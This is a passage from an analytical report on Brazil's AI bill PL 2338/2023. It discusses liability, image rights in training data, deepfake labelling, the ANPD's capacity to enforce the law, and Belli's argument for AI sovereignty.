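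The centre's researchers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Belli, Gaspar and Curzi criticised a general fault rule in a different bill, before PL 2338/2023 existed. Medon defended a text that directs judges to consider risk and autonomy and to reverse the burden when proof is too difficult, which meets much of their objection. He also said in 2022 that different kinds of AI call for different legal solutions. They still disagree about who should match the rules to the cases. In their 2022 paper, Belli, Gaspar and Curzi wanted the law to do it in detail, while the text Medon supports leaves much of this to judges.

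### Faces and voices as training data

Medon explained that a system must train on pictures of children, balls, beaches and play to generate a picture of a child playing with a ball on a beach. Developers often collect such pictures by scraping, or automatically copying material from the internet, and they have scraped photographs of Brazilian children. Brazil's constitution protects a person's image, and a recognisable photograph is also personal data under the LGPD. Medon cited the ANPD's 2024 order against Meta, which rested partly on preliminary findings that the company had used an inappropriate legal basis and lacked safeguards for children's data.

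The draft addressed the subject in Article 66, which says that AI systems using images, audio, voices or video of identifiable people must respect personality rights under the Civil Code and other laws. These are the rights that protect a person's name, image, honour and privacy. Medon proposed a much more detailed article. It would:

- require a person's permission for any commercial use of their image or voice, including training, unless the law makes an exception;
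- ban random and indiscriminate scraping of such material, especially to build databases for facial recognition or for inferring emotions;
- limit each use to specific purposes that the developer has explained to the person;
- ban contracts that let a company recreate a performer indefinitely and for unspecified purposes.

The last rule responds to a demand from voice actors, who fear that one recording contract could replace all their future work.

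The Senate approved Article 66 but none of these additions. *Relatório Grupo de Trabalho Deepfakes*, published in June 2026 by the Secretaria de Políticas Digitais, a federal government office, quotes the approved article in essentially the wording that Medon had shown deputies. The article applies existing rights to AI but does not specify whether training on a public photograph violates them. It is also in the copyright section, where its purpose was to protect artists and performers. The office considered moving it to Article 5, among the rights of everyone affected by AI, and adding a safeguard for free expression.

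Medon's consent rule would give people control over their images, but it could be the most expensive of his proposals. A large company can license an archive of photographs, while a small developer may not be able to afford one or to trace the people in pictures it finds online. His principle of calibration applies here too, but the proposed article does not distinguish between large and small developers.

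### Labels for deepfakes

Article 19 of the draft required AI-generated content to carry an identifier to help people check its authenticity or origin. Creators of artistic works could put the identifier in the credits or metadata if there was no risk of spreading false information. Article 20 required the government to work with companies, researchers and civil society on ways to detect and label synthetic content.

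In a note beside Article 19, Medon asked whether all synthetic content was supposed to be high risk. The article's wording covers any system that generates such content, but it sits among the rules for high-risk systems, and the Senate kept it there. In 2026 the Secretaria de Políticas Digitais concluded that the main deepfake generators would escape the article's duty, because the bill does not treat general-purpose generative systems as high-risk. The broad wording supports the opposite reading, but a developer facing a fine could plausibly argue that the duty applies only to high-risk systems. Medon and Mulholland were both members of the working group behind the 2026 report, which does not necessarily reflect each member's views.

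Medon's replacement for Article 19 uses the EU AI Act's definition of a deepfake: AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and could mislead someone into thinking they are authentic. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake would have to disclose this clearly, with lighter rules for art and satire. Where possible, they would also add markers that other AI systems can read, and social networks and private messaging services would detect and label AI content.

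Two parts of Medon's proposal conflict with the rest of the bill. He would apply the disclosure duty even to private, non-economic uses, which Article 1 excludes from the law. The duty he proposes for platforms is also hard to reconcile with Article 77 on online content, which the committee added a day after he spoke. Congress would have to amend both articles or write explicit exceptions.

Labels also do little for someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake, since the image can humiliate them even if everyone knows it is fake. According to the government report, a US child-protection centre received 485,000 reports of AI-generated images of child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, up from 67,000 a year earlier. In *Grupo de Trabalho*, a September 2025 presentation to the Chamber's special committee, the government called the bill's deepfake provisions insufficient and proposed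 a stronger ban on deepfakes of child sexual abuse and a new ban on intimate deepfakes made without consent. These bans would address the harm more directly than Medon's labelling rule.

### Recreating the dead

In 2023 a Volkswagen advertisement used AI to recreate the singer Elis Regina, who died in 1982. Articles 19, 20 and 66 of the bill contain no specific rule for such cases. Viewers might learn from a label that the singer was artificial, and Article 66 refers back to the Civil Code, but neither establishes whose permission an advertiser needs or how far it extends.

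Medon would let an advertiser recreate a dead person only if that person had given express permission for that specific purpose while alive. Failing that, the advertiser would need the same permission in advance from the spouse or relatives whom the Civil Code allows to defend a dead person's rights. The recreation would also have to respect the public persona the person built in life. Public prosecutors could act against flagrant violations, while respecting the heirs' rights.

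The Senate adopted none of this. The persona rule is the boldest part of the proposal, because the family's consent would not always be enough. It is also the hardest to apply, because a court would have to decide whether a dead singer's persona was compatible with selling cars, and the proposal does not say what happens if the relatives disagree.

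## Whether the law could be enforced, and what regulation alone cannot do

Impact assessments, human review and labels on deepfakes protect people only if a regulator can specify what each rule requires and punish companies that ignore it. Researchers at CTS-FGV first raised doubts about whether Brazil was ready for this before PL 2338/2023 existed, when they criticized PL 21/2020, the short bill of principles that the Chamber passed in 2021.

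### Legislating early and learning little

Belli and colleagues start from the Collingridge dilemma, a standard problem in technology policy. While a technology is new, governments can still shape it, but they do not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are visible, people and businesses depend on the technology, which makes it much harder to change.

The three researchers thought Brazil was legislating early, but with rules that would hardly affect how AI developed and without having made much effort to learn about the technology first. They called this "anti-Collingridge logic" and gave three kinds of evidence.

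The first was the public consultation on the EBIA, the federal government's AI strategy, which ran from December 2019 to March 2020. CTS-FGV took part as an institution and asked for a specialised, independent regulator that could review and license automated decision systems and set auditing requirements for them. The government adopted the strategy in 2021 without creating such a regulator or specifying who was responsible for most of the strategy's actions. The lack of assigned responsibility suggests that the government had not thought about enforcement, although rejecting the proposal does not prove that officials ignored it.

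The researchers then counted who attended the committee that was supposed to carry out the strategy. They sorted attendees by the interests they represented rather than by legal form, because a business lobby such as the CNI is legally a non-profit. At the first meeting, in May 2021, 34 people (42%) came from government and 20 (24.7%) from business associations. Counting each institution once gave shares of 34.8% and 26.1%. Later meetings followed the same pattern, with universities and other civil-society groups under-represented. The ANPD did not appear until the fourth meeting. The ministry in charge never explained how it chose the invitees, and the researchers got no reply when they asked to attend. A working group on legislation and ethics met twice by December 2021 and produced no concrete results.

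Attendance doesn't establish who shaped the decisions, and a government majority is unremarkable on a committee that a ministry runs. The committee also oversaw the strategy, not the bill. The evidence does support the narrower point that Brazil had a forum that could have advised Congress on AI law and barely used it.

The third kind of evidence is the strongest because anyone can check it against the texts. PL 21/2020 contradicted the LGPD in two places. The LGPD forbids the use of personal data for unlawful or abusive discrimination, but the bill only called for companies to "mitigate the possibility" of it. The LGPD also gives people the right to ask for the criteria behind an automated decision, but the bill would have limited transparency about a system's general criteria to cases of potentially considerable risk to fundamental rights. Had the bill passed, a shop that used software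 to refuse someone payment by instalments could have argued that the newer law required no explanation, though courts might have rejected that argument.

Most of this criticism does not apply to PL 2338/2023, which expressly preserves people's rights under the LGPD and sets detailed duties that could change what companies do. Belli and colleagues also praised the Commission of Jurists' consultations, while noting the criticism that the commission's members were all lawyers and none was Black. Their doubts about enforcement apply to the new bill too.

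### A law for show

In March 2024 Belli asked in the title of a JOTA column whether AI regulation would be *para inglês ver*, or "for the English to see". Brazilians use the phrase for rules that exist only for show. They usually trace it to a nineteenth-century ban on the slave trade, which Brazil adopted under British pressure and hardly enforced.

Belli's *Soberania em Inteligência Artificial* (2025) appeared in a book that the two leaders of the Commission of Jurists co-edited. He counts at least fifteen AI bills in five years and calls PL 2338/2023 "without doubt" the most structured and complete. But he says that none specified how the state would inspect companies, enforce the rules and set technical standards. PL 2338/2023 listed the tasks of a "competent authority" without saying which body that would be.

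His main example is Article 19 of the 2023 text. (In the Senate's version, Article 19 covers the labelling of synthetic content.) It required interfaces between people and machines, data management, the separation and organisation of data, and information security all to be "adequate", but did not say how anyone would determine what was adequate.

Belli accepts flexible wording, which helps a law survive changes in technology and helped Congress agree on the LGPD. But he argues that unless someone turns that wording into regulations or technical standards, the law becomes too vague to apply. Giving that job to a regulator with hardly any resources does not help, because such a regulator is "ineffective by default".

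### "Adequate" data management in a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys a system that reads chest X-rays and decides which patients a radiologist should see first. The 2023 bill would require data management adequate to prevent discriminatory bias. The hospital would need to know whether the developer trained the system on data from patients like its own. It would also have to decide whether to compare missed diagnoses by race, sex or age, how large a gap to tolerate, and whether to test again after replacing its scanners.

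The bill contained no answers to these questions. One hospital might rely on the seller's brochure while another tested the system every month on its own patients, and both could call their practice adequate. An inspector would struggle to fine the first hospital, because it could reply that nobody had told it to do more.

A technical standard could clarify what the bill's open wording requires. It could call for, for example, a test on 1,000 local images before use, separate results for each group of patients, and a new test every six months. Its writers would need to understand both medicine and statistics. Hospitals would need the guidance too. Belli and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which fewer than half of Brazil's health providers complied with the LGPD, a law with similarly open wording.

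### What the Senate text settled

Belli's chapter describes the 2023 version of the bill, even though it cites a column from February 2025, after the Senate vote. His complaint about the missing authority was therefore out of date when the chapter appeared, because the Senate had already given that role to the ANPD and the sector regulators. For the hospital, the health regulator would write the specific requirements, within the ANPD's general rules.

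Much of the wording is still open:

| Wording in the Senate text | What depends on it | Who would define it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable efforts, given the state of the art | How much companies must do to make high-risk systems safe | Sector regulators, within the ANPD's general rules |
| Relevant risk to physical or mental integrity | Whether a medical tool is high risk | The health regulator |
| Essential private services | Whether a system that controls access to a service is high risk | The regulator for that sector |
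| Significant impact on fundamental rights | Whether a general-purpose model has systemic risk | The developer at first, then the regulators |
| Excessively difficult proof | Whether a company must disprove a victim's claim | Judges |

The Senate therefore closed the gap that Belli identified, at least on paper, by specifying which bodies fill in the details. Whether those bodies can do so depends on their resources, and the ANPD has the most new work.

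### The ANPD's staff, budget and record

When Belli and colleagues wrote about the ANPD in 2022, it had 72 staff, mostly on loan from other public bodies. Only two or three had a technical background, according to an unofficial estimate from inside the authority. The ANPD had only just gained autonomy from the president's office.

ANPD's legal position is now much stronger. According to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026), a provisional measure turned it into a regulatory agency in September 2025, which gave it more administrative autonomy and lengthened its directors' terms from four years to five. Congress made the change permanent through *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026). The reform also created 200 permanent specialist posts, and *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026) transferred another 66 appointed posts to the agency.

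The agency's staff grew from 50 in 2021 to 157 in 2025, according to *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (Ortunho Junior, 2025), a presentation to the Chamber by the agency's first president. By October 2026 it had 412 staff, according to *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026). But 188 of them were on loan and 171 were on temporary contracts, and the agency had not yet filled its permanent career posts. Temporary staff can stay for up to five years, so the agency could lose much of its expertise just as it is learning to apply an AI law.

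Money is a bigger weakness. The ANPD's discretionary budget, which covers things like computers, premises and outsourced workers, was R$14.0 million in 2025. The government proposed R$15.5 million for 2026, the lowest amount among the twelve regulators that Ortunho Junior compared. The next lowest, the film agency, was to get R$38.4 million, and the health regulator Anvisa R$231.3 million. The ANPD estimated that it needed R$24.7 million in 2026 even without expanding, and R$39.0 million to expand as planned. A gap this large is hard to dismiss as lobbying, although Ortunho Junior had an obvious interest in showing deputies that the agency was poor.

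Despite its small budget, the ANPD announced a fine of R$153.7 million against TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in August 2026 for mishandling children's data (ANPD, 2026). The fine was about ten times the agency's proposed discretionary budget for the year. Such cases are rare. Queiroz reports that the agency opened 36 sanction cases between November 2020 and October 2026 and finished eight. Of the 36, 21 came from a single check on whether organisations had a data protection officer and a contact channel for the public. The agency prefers to correct bad practice before punishing it, so few sanctions need not mean weak enforcement. But the 28 cases still open suggest that it struggles to complete them.

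The ANPD's rule-making record bears most directly on Belli's argument. The agency planned 19 regulatory projects for 2025 and 2026 and had completed or closed two by October 2026. The unfinished ones include rules on AI, health data, minimum security standards and people's rights over their data. In 2022 Belli and colleagues asked how a company could give the "clear and adequate information" the LGPD requires about a decision that depended on a vast number of variables. Four years later the ANPD still had not finished the rules that might answer that question. In September 2026 it asked the public for suggestions for its 2027–2028 agenda, with AI again among the topics (ANPD, 2026).

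The new staff are not all available for AI either. Since September 2025 the ANPD has also enforced the ECA Digital, a law protecting children online, and its annual report describes the extra people and money as essential for that task. *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* (Lobato, 2026) reports that the agency is setting up an AI centre to train specialists and analyse systems. It has also selected three startups for a supervised test scheme. The agency buys in some of its expertise, and *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria para estudos* (Queiroz, 2026) identifies five consultancy contracts for research on AI and other core tasks. Hiring will not be easy. In December the agency opened the job of running its data-breach investigations to private-sector candidates, at a salary about 50% below the market reference used in *ANPD abre ao mercado comando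 da área que investiga vazamentos de dados* (Queiroz, 2026).

"Ineffective by default" is now too harsh a description of the ANPD, but Belli's broader warning, that passing a law and creating a regulator is only the beginning, has held up well. Judging by its record so far, the agency could probably pursue a few serious AI cases, but it would take years to write the rules that ordinary companies and hospitals need.

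### Seven needs besides risk rules

Even a well-funded regulator would address only part of what concerns Belli. He defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems while keeping control over them. He links it to Article 219 of Brazil's constitution, which makes technological autonomy a national goal. In his view a country needs eight things to achieve it, and regulating risk is only one. The others are:

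| Element | Why it matters | Belli's assessment of Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers need it to train models | Good laws on privacy and open data, but timid enforcement and no national data strategy |
| Software and models | Those who write them decide which values to build in | An early adopter of free software that did too little to produce its own |
| Computing power | Large models need it for training and use | Far from producing advanced chips or servers |
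| Meaningful connectivity | People can use only the services they can reach | Wide coverage, but poor-quality access for most people |
| Reliable electricity | Data centres run day and night | Strong, thanks to hydropower, but vulnerable to drought and poor planning |
| Talent | A country needs people who can build AI and understand it | A new digital education policy that neglects adults |
| Cybersecurity | Attackers can target AI systems or use them as weapons | Rules for some sectors, but no general law or national agency |

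Belli calls the eight elements a "stack" because a weakness in one can undermine the rest. For instance, Brazil could train a good model and still depend on foreign cloud companies to run it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of the global cloud market.

Cybersecurity has improved little since he wrote. CTS-FGV proposed a general law and a national agency in a 2023 study, but *TCU mantém alerta de alto risco cibernético* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the agency still did not exist in October 2026. The federal audit court had just found that none of the 239 federal bodies with complete assessments had fully adopted a basic set of protections.

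### Phone plans that favour a few apps

Zero-rating is Belli's best example of a problem that an AI risk law would miss. Many Brazilian mobile plans include a small monthly data allowance but do not count certain apps, usually the dominant social networks, against it. Once customers use up their allowance, those apps may be all they can open. Belli reports that more than 70% of connected Brazilians, and about 85% of those on the lowest incomes, mainly have access to the few apps that such plans exempt.

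This gives the favoured companies two advantages in AI. They can collect far more data for training models than any Brazilian competitor, and they have a huge audience on which to test new products. Meta already offers its AI assistant inside its apps, whereas a customer without mobile data could not open a Brazilian rival's service. Enforcing every article of PL 2338/2023 would not remove these advantages, because the bill does not deal with phone plans.

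Belli overstates his case when he concludes that the federal AI plan's spending on Brazilian models and computing power will be "relatively useless" while 78% of the population lacks meaningful connectivity. He treats the 78% as people who can reach only sponsored social networks, but the survey behind the figure also measures factors such as devices, cost and connection speed. Someone can score badly on it and still have access to the whole internet. Hospitals, schools and public offices could also use Brazilian models without relying on anyone's phone plan. His argument is much stronger for consumer apps, because people already have a free rival from Meta on their phones.

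### Protectionism, cost and industrial policy

Belli wants more suppliers, not isolation, and he supports trade and common international rules on data. This is his reply to the objection that "sovereignty" means shutting out foreign technology, which could leave Brazilians with worse and more expensive tools. He accepts that governments have used the idea to justify protectionism and even authoritarian control. He thinks individuals and communities should have control too, not only the state.

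Some of his recommendations are harder to reconcile with this. He regrets that Brazil did not stimulate demand by having public bodies buy Brazilian software, as China does with its own. Such a policy is a form of protection, because it helps local firms by steering public money away from foreign ones. It may still be justified, for example where a ministry would otherwise depend on one supplier.

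Belli concedes that the task may be "Herculean" for countries in the Global South and that some will never manage it. He suggests free software and open AI models as a cheaper route. These save on licences, but a hospital that runs an open model still needs chips or cloud services, where Brazil is most dependent. He gives no overall budget and does not rank the eight elements, so the framework is of little use to a government that can afford only two or three of them. The proposed tax breaks for data centres show that a single element can cost billions of reais. A foreign-owned data centre would also add computing power without necessarily giving Brazil control over it.

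There is also a case for keeping industrial policy out of a risk law. A biased hiring tool harms applicants just as much if a Brazilian company built it. The Senate's version simplifies duties for projects that promote technological autonomy, so pursuing a goal that Belli values could mean protecting people less. Adding telecoms, energy and education to the bill would also give Congress more to disagree about.

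Belli wants a national strategy that connects all eight elements, with the responsible authorities sharing information, rather than a single law that covers them all. But he also writes that it is conceptually wrong to try to "regulate AI" without considering every element and how they interact. The TikTok fine counts against the strong version of that claim, since Brazil punished a foreign platform that it had not learned to replace. Walter Gaspar, one of Belli's co-authors on the earlier paper, and two colleagues asked in a 2024 article whether the federal AI plan could bring about AI sovereignty.

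The government may be moving towards Belli's broader approach. In its companion bill, the SIA's full name describes it as a national system for the "development, regulation and governance" of AI, according to *Brazil's AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Barbieri Advogados. Combining development and regulation could produce the coordination Belli wants, but it could also allow officials who are trying to build up an industry to regulate it leniently.
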